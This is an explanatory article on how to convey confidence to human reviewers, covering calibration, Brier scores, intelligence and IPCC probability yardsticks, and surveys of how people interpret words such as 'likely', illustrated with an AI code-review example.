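# Communicating confidence to human reviewers: probability words, numbers and what readers make of them

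## What a reviewer needs to know about uncertainty

Uncertainty communication means telling people how sure one is of a claim so that they can decide what to do about it. Doctors do it with diagnoses, weather services with rain, and intelligence agencies with the plans of foreign governments. More recently, researchers have tried to get language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, to do it too. The author of a report can use a word ("likely"), a number ("80%") or a remark about the evidence ("there is only one source"). A reviewer must then accept the report, check it or reject it, and usually has no time to check everything.

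Suppose a software company uses an AI system to check code changes before they go live. A programmer has changed the part of a billing program that writes log files, and the system has to assess whether someone without permission could now read a customer's name, address or card number. It returns one line, "The change is probably safe, high confidence." The reviewer has one afternoon for a queue of such reports, and checking one properly takes an hour.

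Suppose a missed leak would take twenty hours to repair, and a one-hour check always finds a leak if there is one. The expected loss from accepting the report unchecked is twenty hours times the probability of a leak, so checking saves time on average when that probability is above 5%. If "probably safe" means an 80% chance of no leak, the expected loss is four hours and the reviewer should check. If it means a 97% chance, the expected loss is 36 minutes and the reviewer should move on. "Probably" fits both probabilities, and "high confidence" has at least three readings.

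A statement of confidence may make "probably" more precise, for example by giving a 95% chance that a change is safe. This is a stated likelihood, which is the probability, in words or numbers, that a report assigns to a claim.

"High confidence" may instead describe the evidence. In this sense, called analytic confidence, it rates how sound and stable the evidence and reasoning behind a stated likelihood are. Suppose the system followed the altered data through every function that touches it but could not rule out one configuration. "Probably" might then mean 75%, and "high confidence" would mean that the 75% is well founded and unlikely to change. Intelligence agencies treat likelihood and analytic confidence separately. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* has a framework for each, and *ICD 203*, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the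 US intelligence agencies, makes the same distinction. Even experienced readers can confuse the two. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University in the United States, senior officials' questions revealed confusion when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence.

When people who build language models talk about confidence, they often mean answer confidence, the system's stated probability that the answer it has just given is correct. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes most research on uncertainty in these models as work on this quantity, though the paper itself is about estimating whether a model can answer a question before it produces a word. If the answer is simply "safe", answer confidence is the same number as the probability that the change is safe. The two can differ when the answer includes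 a judgement about uncertainty. Suppose the rules on who may read the log are in a file that nobody gave the system. The right answer is "the code does not settle it", and a good system could be 95% confident in that answer while giving the change only a 50% chance of being safe. A reviewer who reads the 95% as the probability of safety will approve a change that the system considers as likely to be unsafe as safe.

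### Probability as degree of belief

A code change either exposes customer data or it doesn't, so an 80% chance that it is safe describes the state of someone's information about the code. Philosophers call this the subjective interpretation of probability, in which a probability is a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition of degrees of belief in terms of bets. A person's degree of belief in a claim is *p* if *p* is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. For example, someone who regards $80 as the fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the change is safe, and nothing otherwise, believes to degree 0.8 that it is safe.

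The prices must also be consistent with each other. A person who would pay $80 for the bet on "safe" and $30 for a matching bet on "not safe" spends $110 on a pair that returns exactly $100, losing $10 whatever the code contains. The standard argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability starts from sure losses like this. The betting definition has known weaknesses, since people may refuse to bet, or buy only at one price and sell only at a higher one. But a reviewer can't refuse, because every decision is in a sense a bet, as Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who developed this view in the 1920s, observed. A reviewer who accepts a report unchecked risks twenty hours of repair to save one hour.

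A person's degrees of belief can be consistent with each other and still be poor estimates. Ramsey asked what degree of belief it would be best to have that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome. His answer, which leads to the idea of calibration, was that it should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

### Calibration

Stated probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% should be true. Calibration has to be judged over many claims because, as Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), no single outcome can refute a probability other than 0% or 100%. If a change with a 90% chance of being safe leaks, the 90% may still have been sensible. A few hundred such figures, compared with their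 outcomes, can show whether a system is well calibrated. Here is an invented record for the AI system in the example.

| Stated probability that the change is safe | Reports | Changes that proved safe | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |

The system is calibrated at 50% but badly overconfident at 70%, so a reviewer who knows the record can read its "70%" as something like "52%". Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true rate were 70% and the changes were independent, the number of safe ones in a hundred would typically differ from 70 by four or five (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), about 4.6), but 52 is 18 below, nearly four standard deviations. With only ten reports, finding five safe changes instead of the expected seven would be almost no evidence of overconfidence.

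Such a table needs claims that someone can later mark true or false. Fischhoff argues that people have a feeling for what 70% means in a rain forecast, but are often unsure whether it refers to the share of the day, the share of the area, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station (in the United States, it is the last). "Exposes customer data" needs an equally clear definition. If one person counts a leak to the company's own staff and another doesn't, they will draw up different tables from the same reports. The table will also count leaks that nobody notices as safe changes, which makes the system look better than it is.

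### The Brier score

A calibration table takes many reports to fill, but a Brier score can be calculated for a single report. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. If a report gives a change a 90% chance of being safe, it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the change is safe and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it isn't. A more cautious estimate of 60% would score 0.16 if the change is safe, which is slightly worse, and 0.36 if it isn't, which is much better. A system's score is the average over all its reports.

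The meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised it to settle a quarrel about grading forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters to write down whatever would score well, even when they expected something else. His score removes the temptation. If someone's real degree of belief is *q* and they state *p*, the score they should expect is

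(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Nothing they write can change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A person who believes 70% and says so expects 0.21, while the same person claiming 100% expects 0.30. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the ones given here.)

### Discrimination

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reviewer choose what to check. For example, 900 of 1,000 changes might be safe and 100 might leak, and the reviewer might have time to check only 200. System A gives every change a 90% chance of being safe. System B gives 800 changes a 98% chance, and 784 of those are safe. It gives the other 200 a 58% chance, and 116 of those are safe. Both systems are perfectly calibrated. System C sorts the changes into the same two groups as B but gives them much lower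 probabilities.

| System | Stated probability of "safe" | Leaks found in 200 checks | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every change | about 20, by luck | 0.090 |
| B | 98% for 800 changes, 58% for 200 | 84 | 0.064 |
| C | 60% for the same 800, 30% for the same 200 | 84 | 0.196 |

System A lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher numbers than false ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. A gets 0.5, the value for pure guessing, and B and C both get about 0.86. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates, which is zero for A and B and 0.36 for C. Chen and colleagues report the two measures separately.

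Which property matters depends on the decision. If a reviewer only wants to know which 200 changes to look at first, C works as well as B, because only the order matters. A reviewer who applies the 5% rule from the log-file example needs the numbers themselves to be right. B gives the other 800 changes a 2% risk of a leak, so the reviewer can accept those and check only the 200. C gives the same 800 a 40% risk, and A gives every change a 10% risk, so with either system the reviewer would check all 1,000.

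The Brier score combines the two properties. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into components in 1973, and Fischhoff's essay in Issues in Science and Technology lists them. In the example, the starting value depends only on how often the claims come true. It is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is also A's score. B's sorting lowers the score by 0.026. C gets the same reduction, but a penalty of 0.131 is then added because its numbers don't match the frequencies. Brier had already warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. He wrote that the most useful forecasts generally lie near 0 or 100%. So when a vendor claims that its system is "well calibrated", the reviewer still needs to ask how far its numbers spread.

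### The same number on a strong or a weak basis

None of these measures shows what an individual figure rests on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares two coins. One is known to be fair, and about half of a hundred observed tosses have come up heads. The other may be biased either way and has never been tossed. The probability of heads is 50% for both, but for the fair coin that figure rests on solid information, while for the untested coin it rests on having no reason to favour either side. The philosopher James Joyce describes the two coins as equal in the balance of evidence but different in its weight. John Maynard Keynes made much the same point in 1921, arguing that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but either way gives the conclusion more support.

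The difference shows when new evidence arrives. If each coin lands heads ten times in a row, the fair coin's chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. For the untested coin, Laplace's rule treats every possible bias as equally likely at the start and puts the chance of another head after *N* heads in a row at (N + 1)/(N + 2). That gives 67% after one head and 92% after ten.

Suppose two reports each give an 80% chance that a software change will leak no data this week. For the first, the system never opened the file and relied only on the fact that four in five past changes of this type caused no trouble. For the second, it read all the code and found one danger, a data leak if two requests arrive at the same instant. Traffic records put the chance of that happening this week at one in five. Ten minutes reading the first file could move its estimate to 99% or to 10%, while ten more minutes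 on the second would probably change nothing. Since both reports give the same probability, the reviewer can tell where to spend the ten minutes only if they also state their analytic confidence.

Philosophers disagree about how to represent the amount of evidence behind a probability. Some replace the single number with a range, so that a coin known to be fair gets exactly 50% and an untested coin gets everything from 0 to 100%. But the width of the range is not a dependable measure of how much evidence there is, because it may stay wide despite plenty of evidence if two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about which way a coin leans. Other philosophers keep the single number and represent the difference by how much new evidence would change it, though that alone does not explain why many people would rather bet on the fair coin. Intelligence agencies take a more practical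 approach and rate the basis for a judgment in words, under their own rules.

### Why authors like words and readers want numbers

Bodenberger and Thommes, in *Words or Numbers?*, describe how people who send messages prefer to express uncertainty in words, which leaves recipients with imprecise information. Fischhoff's essay lists experts' reasons for avoiding numbers. Some feel that a number claims more precision than they have. Others assume that the uncertainty is obvious, doubt that lay readers can handle it, expect to be punished for candour, or never learned how to put a number on a judgement. Words are also safer for the author, since nobody can compute a Brier score for "probably". Words can also imply advice. "There is some chance of a leak" encourages the reviewer to check and "a leak is unlikely" encourages acceptance, though both could describe a 10% chance. Collins and Mandel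 (2019) discuss this effect, called directionality, in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. A reader who has to weigh an hour's work against a possible leak wants a number, and Fischhoff concludes that experts who stick to words put their own preferences above the decision-maker's needs. That seems right for the log-file case. The worry about false precision is partly justified, because a bare "50%" looks just as solid for the untested coin as for the fair coin. But "probably" doesn't show the weak basis either, so it is better to state the basis next to the number. Governments have mostly looked for a compromise, in which authors keep their words and an official table ties each word to a range of numbers.

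## How probability yardsticks are defined

Sherman Kent drew up such a table, or yardstick, in the 1950s, when he sat on the CIA board that oversaw National Intelligence Estimates, the joint forecasts of the US intelligence agencies. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* traces the idea to one badly chosen phrase.

In March 1951 an estimate on the danger of a Soviet-backed invasion of Yugoslavia concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he'd had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the wording, the same question. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.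 This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had really agreed on the earlier ones.

### Kent's table and its opponents

Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, started with the word "possible". They reserved it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. They also banned adjectives in front of it, because a phrase like "serious possibility" sounds like a statement of odds but doesn't tell the reader what the odds are. Where there is evidence for odds, the writer should give them. Kent remarked that a three-legged horse could possibly win a race, but anyone can see that the odds against it are overwhelming.

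For claims with odds, they first listed eleven phrases and assigned each a number. They soon gave this up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them anyway. They then started with the numbers instead and settled on five bands.

| Kent's phrase | Probability | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
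| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Even Kent used the table loosely. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table centres on 30%, but told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four. He also told them that something "almost certain" not to happen had a chance of 5% or less, although his lowest band runs up to 12%.

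Some colleagues liked the table and pasted it on their office walls. Others laughed at it, and those Kent called the "poets" opposed it on principle. One of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for when the evidence was too thin for "probably" but the writer still wanted to suggest some likelihood. Kent called this fudging. He conceded their best point, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the author chooses the word.

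Kent also gave up hope of limiting authors to five phrases, because synonyms kept appearing. As he remembered it, "we believe" joined the "probable" band through General Smith, then the head of the CIA, whom no drafter was going to correct. Kent noticed that combining such phrases causes trouble. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" would strictly mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which almost no writer intends. He decided to let "likely" express the odds and treat "we believe" as modesty.

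Kent never got the table into every estimate, but it outlasted the quarrel. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, a history of these efforts, quotes Kent's recollection that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later printed the table inside the cover of its estimates and used the vocabulary rigorously. From 2005, the national estimates included a box that ranked the main phrases by likelihood but gave no numbers. When Marchio was writing, ODNI was preparing a numerical scale for all the US intelligence agencies, which he described as an adaptation of Kent's table.

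### Four scales in use

That scale appeared in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203. Two later amendments cover staff training and an ombuds office and do not change the scale. The UK scale is the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which the UK government published in its present form in March 2025. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, takes its scale from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, IPCC authors used the same note for the sixth assessment.

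NATO's scale is the most likely to be out of date. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, describe it as a five-term scale from NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine. A catalogue of technical standards now lists the 2016 edition of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* as inactive, so NATO may have changed the ranges since.

| US (ICD 203) | UK (PHIA) | NATO (2016) | IPCC |
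|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, ≈95% to <100% | | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, ≈80–90% | Top band, above 90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, ≈55–75% | Likely, 60–90% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, ≈40% to <50% | Even chance, 40–60% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
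| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, ≈25–35% | Two bands, below 40% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, ≈10–20% | | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, >0% to ≈5% | | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The IPCC also allows three extra terms where they fit: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

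### What "likely" permits

Suppose a report calls the code change from the log-file example "likely" to be safe. A missed leak would lose twenty hours, and a check takes one. On the US scale, the chance of a leak is between 20% and 45%, so accepting the report unchecked has an expected loss of four to nine hours. The expected loss is five to nine hours on the UK scale and two to eight on NATO's. On all three scales, the reviewer should check. On the IPCC scale, "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from zero to nearly seven hours, and the reviewer can't decide whether to check from the word alone.

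The same probability can also have different names on different scales. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale and "highly likely" on the UK one, but only "likely" on the NATO and IPCC scales. A 58% chance is "likely" on the US and UK scales, an "even chance" on NATO's and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Only probabilities from 66% to 75% count as "likely" on all four. If a report uses the word without naming its yardstick, readers have to guess which range it refers to, even if the author followed a yardstick exactly.

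### Bands that touch, leave gaps or overlap

The US bands share their end points, so a claim with an 80% chance may be called "likely" or "very likely". The sharp boundaries between bands matter more than this overlap. Analysts who estimate 79% and 81% must use different words even though they almost agree, and analysts who estimate 56% and 79% must use the same word despite disagreeing considerably. Mastrandrea and colleagues reduce this problem by describing the IPCC's boundaries as "fuzzy".

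The UK scale leaves a gap of about five percentage points between neighbouring bands, so that no number belongs to two terms. An analyst whose estimate is 78% has to decide whether it is nearer to "likely" or "highly likely". The scale also has no term for exactly 50%, so someone who thinks the chances are even must lean one way or use other words. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) asks analysts to state and explain what any probability wording from outside the Yardstick means.

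A term for 50% is useful when the chances are even, as with a fair coin, but authors may also be tempted to use it when they don't know the probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues explicitly forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and say authors should describe the state of the evidence instead. Kent would have written only "possible" in such cases.

The British term for the band just below 50%, "realistic possibility", breaks Kent's rule against adjectives, though the Yardstick does give it a range. It also makes the scale asymmetrical. On the US scale every band has a mirror image, so if a change is "likely" to be safe (55–80%), a leak is "unlikely" (20–45%). On the UK scale a change that is "likely" to be safe has a 25–45% chance of leaking, and a leak is "unlikely" at 30% but "a realistic possibility" at 42%. The second phrase sounds much more like a warning,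 although a report on safety would use "likely" in both cases. Kent had the opposite worry, that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" would make readers more dismissive than the author intended. One remedy, which Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend for framing effects in general, is to report both sides, here the chance that the change is safe and the chance that it leaks.

The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" and "very likely" both run up to 100%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". This suits an author whose evidence shows that a probability is at least two in three but not how much higher it is. The drawback is that excessive caution is harder to detect. If an author calls a hundred claims "likely" and 95 prove true, a reader using the US scale, where "likely" stops at 80%, can conclude that the author was too cautious. On the IPCC scale, the same record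 fits the word. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the language that conveys the most information, which should discourage "likely" where "very likely" would do, but "likely" would still be correct.

### How many bands, and how many words for each

Kent cut eleven bands to five because neither the evidence nor the reader could support more. The US and UK scales now have seven, and the IPCC has ten terms, counting its three extra ones. No fixed set of bands can suit every decision, because a band tells a reviewer what to do only if it falls entirely on one side of the probability at which the decision changes. In the log-file example, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a leak is above 5%. On the US scale, "almost no chance" ends at 5% and "very unlikely" begins there, so an American analyst's word would tell the reviewer whether to check. The IPCC's "very unlikely" would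 not, because it runs from 0 to 10%. If a leak took only four hours to repair, the decision would change at 25%, and the US term "unlikely" would not tell the reviewer whether to check, because it covers 20% to 45%.

The scales also differ at the extremes. The lowest US band does not go below 1%, so the directive has no phrase for a chance of one in a thousand. The UK's "remote chance" covers both that chance and one of 4%. Only the IPCC has a separate term for chances below 1%, which makes sense because it has to write about rare and irreversible damage.

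Synonyms bring back some of the vagueness that a yardstick is meant to remove. A reader who sees "likely" in one sentence and "probable" in the next may look for a difference that the author didn't intend. The UK scale puts both words in the same band. ODNI provides two rows of terms, one based on "likely" and the other on "probable", and strongly encourages analysts to stay within one row. Analysts who mix them must state in the report that the terms mean the same. The range assigned to a phrase can also change over time. Kent accepted "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", which he put at 87–99%, while the UK scale now puts "highly likely" at about 80–90%.

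People within one organisation can agree on what a probability word means and still use it differently from other organisations. Kent complained that military attachés graded the content of reports from 1 to 6 with "possibly true" in third place, meaning a middling probability. Photo-interpreters used "possible" roughly where he used "probable", and "probable" where he used "almost certain". Decades later, a draft of NATO's intelligence doctrine still puts "possibly true" third in its grades for the credibility of information.

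Government delegates approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence before it is published, and they can also use the strict vocabulary to obstruct this process. *Uncertainty* reports that at the 2021 session, the Saudi delegation objected to the word "dominant" because it did not belong to the IPCC's calibrated language, and repeatedly used demands for quantification to slow the proceedings. The German delegation, by contrast, asked why one finding was called "virtually certain" rather than stated as a fact. The chapter also argues that the vocabulary keeps research that is hard to express in these terms, such as interpretive social science, out of the IPCC's key findings.

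### Do numbers claim too much precision?

The UK government says it uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could look more exact than the evidence allows. It used academic research to help choose terms and ranges that would match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. It also hopes the Yardstick will make analysts more disciplined, since they might otherwise write that something "might happen" and leave readers to work out whether they had made a judgement.

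The argument has some merit against "57%" but much less against "55 to 75%", the range the UK government prints beside "likely". Mandel and Irwin treat a range such as "60% to 80%" as an imprecise numerical probability, a third option besides a word and a single figure. An author can choose the width and centre of the range to fit the evidence. Someone who thinks a probability lies between 70% and 85% can write that range, but no term on the US or UK scale covers it. "Likely" excludes the upper part, and "very likely" or "highly likely" excludes the lower part. For the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution to the verbal terms when there is enough information to give one.

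It is unclear whether US policy lets an analyst write a percentage alone. Marchio reported that the draft of the new directive would let analysts use numerical probabilities or the equivalent terms. The final text requires "one of the following sets of terms" and prints the percentages as a third row below the two rows of words.

In January 1976 the American Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began putting percentages on judgements in some of its reports. General Samuel Wilson, who became its director that year, felt that if weather forecasters could use percentages, intelligence analysts could do better too. The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinion. Of the 128 who replied, a majority favoured the numbers, and in July the agency extended them to all major judgements in one series of short reports. Five out of six readers didn't reply, so the survey is weak evidence of what the whole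 audience thought, and a 1977 study of 97 producers and users of intelligence found no great demand for numerical scales. The practice continued at least until August 1977. Marchio found no definitive record of why it ended, but thinks the departure of the officials who had pushed for it was among the main causes.

Several analysts in the trial had worried about false precision, because a percentage could make a hunch look more exact than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, thought the percentages did not always work well, partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because nobody consistently tracked whether the judgements came true. The lack of tracking seems the more serious problem. Without a record, nobody can tell whether an analyst's "70%" is well calibrated, and putting the estimate into words does not fix this.

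A yardstick makes some checking possible. The UK Government asks that a judgement contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can contradict it. Over many judgements, those called "likely" should come true about 55% to 75% of the time. Readers can also calculate a rough Brier score for a single judgement. If a "likely" claim proves true, its score lies between (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06 and (0.55 − 1)² = 0.20, and if it proves false, between 0.30 and 0.56. An author who wrote 72% would get an exact score in either case, and could learn whether 72% was a better estimate than 60%.

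### Yardsticks in writing about AI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has used the Yardstick in public assessments of AI. In January 2024 it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years, meaning a probability of about 95% or more. Some people who write about AI safety have suggested borrowing an official scale. Their discussion identified an advantage for each of two scales: the IPCC's terms make finer distinctions near 0 and 100%, and the UK's ranges don't overlap.

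Finer distinctions between small probabilities matter when the possible harm is large. If a failure would waste a thousand hours and an hour's check would reliably prevent it, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.1%. "Remote chance" and the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" both include probabilities above and below 0.1%, so the author would have to give a number.

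## What numbers people and language models attach to the words

When a report doesn't define its probability words, readers have to supply the numbers themselves. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's CIA book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes an early survey of 23 NATO officers. They read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", which differed only in the probability phrase, and wrote down the percentage each would convey to them in an intelligence report. The officers largely agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on the other phrases. Their answers did not follow Kent's table, although they knew it.

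Heuer also describes an analyst who put numbers on the wording of one of his own articles. He had written "The cease-fire is holding but could be broken within a week" and meant a 30% chance that it would be broken. A colleague who had helped him write the article thought it meant 80%. Vague words can also prolong a dispute between people who barely disagree. Heuer argued for months with a colleague over whether a source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under hostile control. When they exchanged numbers, each claimed only "at least 51%" for his own side.

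### Stable averages, scattered readers

Average readings are much more consistent than individual ones. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiles average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions, instructions and contexts differed. Groups within one study can agree even more closely. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked physicians, medical students and other medical professionals to assign percentages to 12 expressions, and the three groups' medians were almost the same.

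A report usually has one reviewer, and individuals differ much more than group averages do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Participants chose from 21 answers, ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. On average, an answer matched that of a randomly chosen participant only about 18% of the time.

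A small 2019 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, who teaches computer science at the University of Illinois, shows how widely people's readings of particular phrases vary. He asked his social media contacts about 17 phrases, and 123 people, mostly undergraduates, replied. These are their answers for nine of the phrases.

| Phrase | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% |
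| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% |
| Probable | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |
| Improbable | 10% | 5–22.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 5–10% |

Even when people's readings of a phrase fall within a narrow range, the differences can affect what they do. Suppose a report on the altered log file calls a leak "highly unlikely", and the reviewer checks only when the chance of a leak is above 5%. At least half of these respondents would read the phrase as 5% or less and have no reason to check, but at least a quarter would read it as 10% or more and should check.

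A much larger dataset comes from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgements. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes it in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* as a response to the small size of earlier surveys. According to the methods page, Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), each person compared ten pairs of phrases and then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order. Nobody rated "almost no chance" above "will happen", but participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability. More than half of the percentages were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in a five, so most people seem to use a scale of about twenty steps at most. Nationality made little difference, as an American would say about 72% where a British participant would say 70%.

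With about 5,000 participants, the random error in the mean answer for each phrase is small. If the answers for a phrase had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of their mean would be 20/√5000, or about 0.3 points. But the participants chose to take the quiz, and people interested enough in probability words to do so may read them differently from a busy reviewer. Recruiting more participants in the same way would not correct for any such difference.

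### "Possible" and "realistic possibility"

Mosteller and Youtz found one clear exception to the stable averages, the word "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, use the 1990 synthesis as their human benchmark and describe two clusters of answers for "possible", one near zero and one near 50%.

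Both readings of "possible" make sense. Strictly, the word means only that something is not ruled out, which is how Kent used it. A reader who has to turn that into a number may pick 50%, because the word gives no reason to lean either way. Another may reason that an author who thought the event probable would have said so, and conclude that the chance is small. The average for people, about 37%, may therefore describe hardly anyone. If 71% of readers said 50% and 29% said 5%, the average would be 37%, though nobody gave that answer.

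In Kucharski's quiz, "realistic possibility" had the highest variance of all the phrases. The UK scale puts it just below 50%. The adjective probably adds to the variance, because "realistic" may mean not far-fetched, which would fit a 15% chance, or something people should seriously expect, which suggests more than 50%. The result supports Kent's ban on adjectives in front of "possible". Kucharski also points out that the phrase often appears in headlines, where most readers will not know the official range.

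### Negative wording

On average, people place "unlikely" much closer to 0% than they place "likely" to 100%. Mosteller and Youtz describe the pattern with a simple rule: adding a modifier such as "very" or a negation such as "un-" gives a phrase half as far from its end of the scale as the original phrase was from its own. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points below 100%, so the rule puts "very likely" 15 points below 100%, at 85%. It puts "unlikely" 15 points above zero, at 15%, and "very unlikely" at 7.5%.

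The rule fits the averages well. It predicts that the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 instead of 100, and that those for "very likely" and "very unlikely" add up to 92.5. In the human benchmark that Petridis and colleagues use, the sums are 85 and 93.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found a similar asymmetry in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. Positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except in phrases containing the word "chance". Participants in the experiment gave the best number for each expression, marked the range of numbers it could cover, and chose expressions to suit given percentages. The three methods agreed closely.

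So an author can change the reader's estimate without meaning to. On the US scale, "the change is likely to be safe" and "a leak is unlikely" are equivalent. But by the halving rule, a reader with no key would infer a 30% chance of a leak from the first and a 15% chance from the second. If a leak would take twenty hours to repair, the expected loss is six hours under the first estimate and three under the second.

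Negative wording may also make readers' interpretations less precise. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Michael Smithson, David Budescu and others that found this effect separately from any change in the average. They also cite a 2019 study that found it again in a larger sample of the general public. The Illinois answers fit this pattern only in part. The range covering the middle half of answers is twice as wide for "unlikely" as for "likely", but narrower for "highly unlikely" than for "highly likely".

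### What the reader already believes

The number readers attach to a phrase also depends on the event it describes. In a 1986 experiment, Thomas Wallsten and two colleagues put the same phrases into sentences about common and rare events, and readers gave higher numbers when the event was common. In 1990 Elke Weber and Denis Hilton used medical scenarios to study the effect of the event's severity as well as its frequency, or base rate. The effects of severity and frequency are hard to separate because many of the most serious illnesses are also rare. Kong and colleagues limited both effects by asking about an unnamed symptom in a patient with an unspecified disease.

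Readers who adjust a probability word for the base rate can count the same evidence twice. Suppose an author knows that leaks from log files are rare, takes this into account and writes "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance. If a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 10% because such leaks are rare, the reader has counted that fact again.

Heuer calls these expressions "empty shells" that readers fill with what they already believe. He gives the example of an American ambassador in Cairo who reads that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy. An ambassador who already puts the risk at one in a hundred and one who puts it at one in four can both take the report as confirmation. The first then does very little and the second takes extensive precautions, but neither learns anything from the report.

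The experimental evidence suggests a weaker effect. Mosteller and Youtz reviewed studies of context and called its effects mild. Belem and colleagues gave people sentences in which a speaker expressed uncertainty about statements that were plainly true or false, such as one naming the capital of Peru. Whether the statement was true changed people's readings only slightly. But participants were told explicitly to estimate what the speaker believed. A reviewer deciding what to check has no such instruction and can easily judge how plausible the claim seems instead of what the author meant.

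### Words that imply advice

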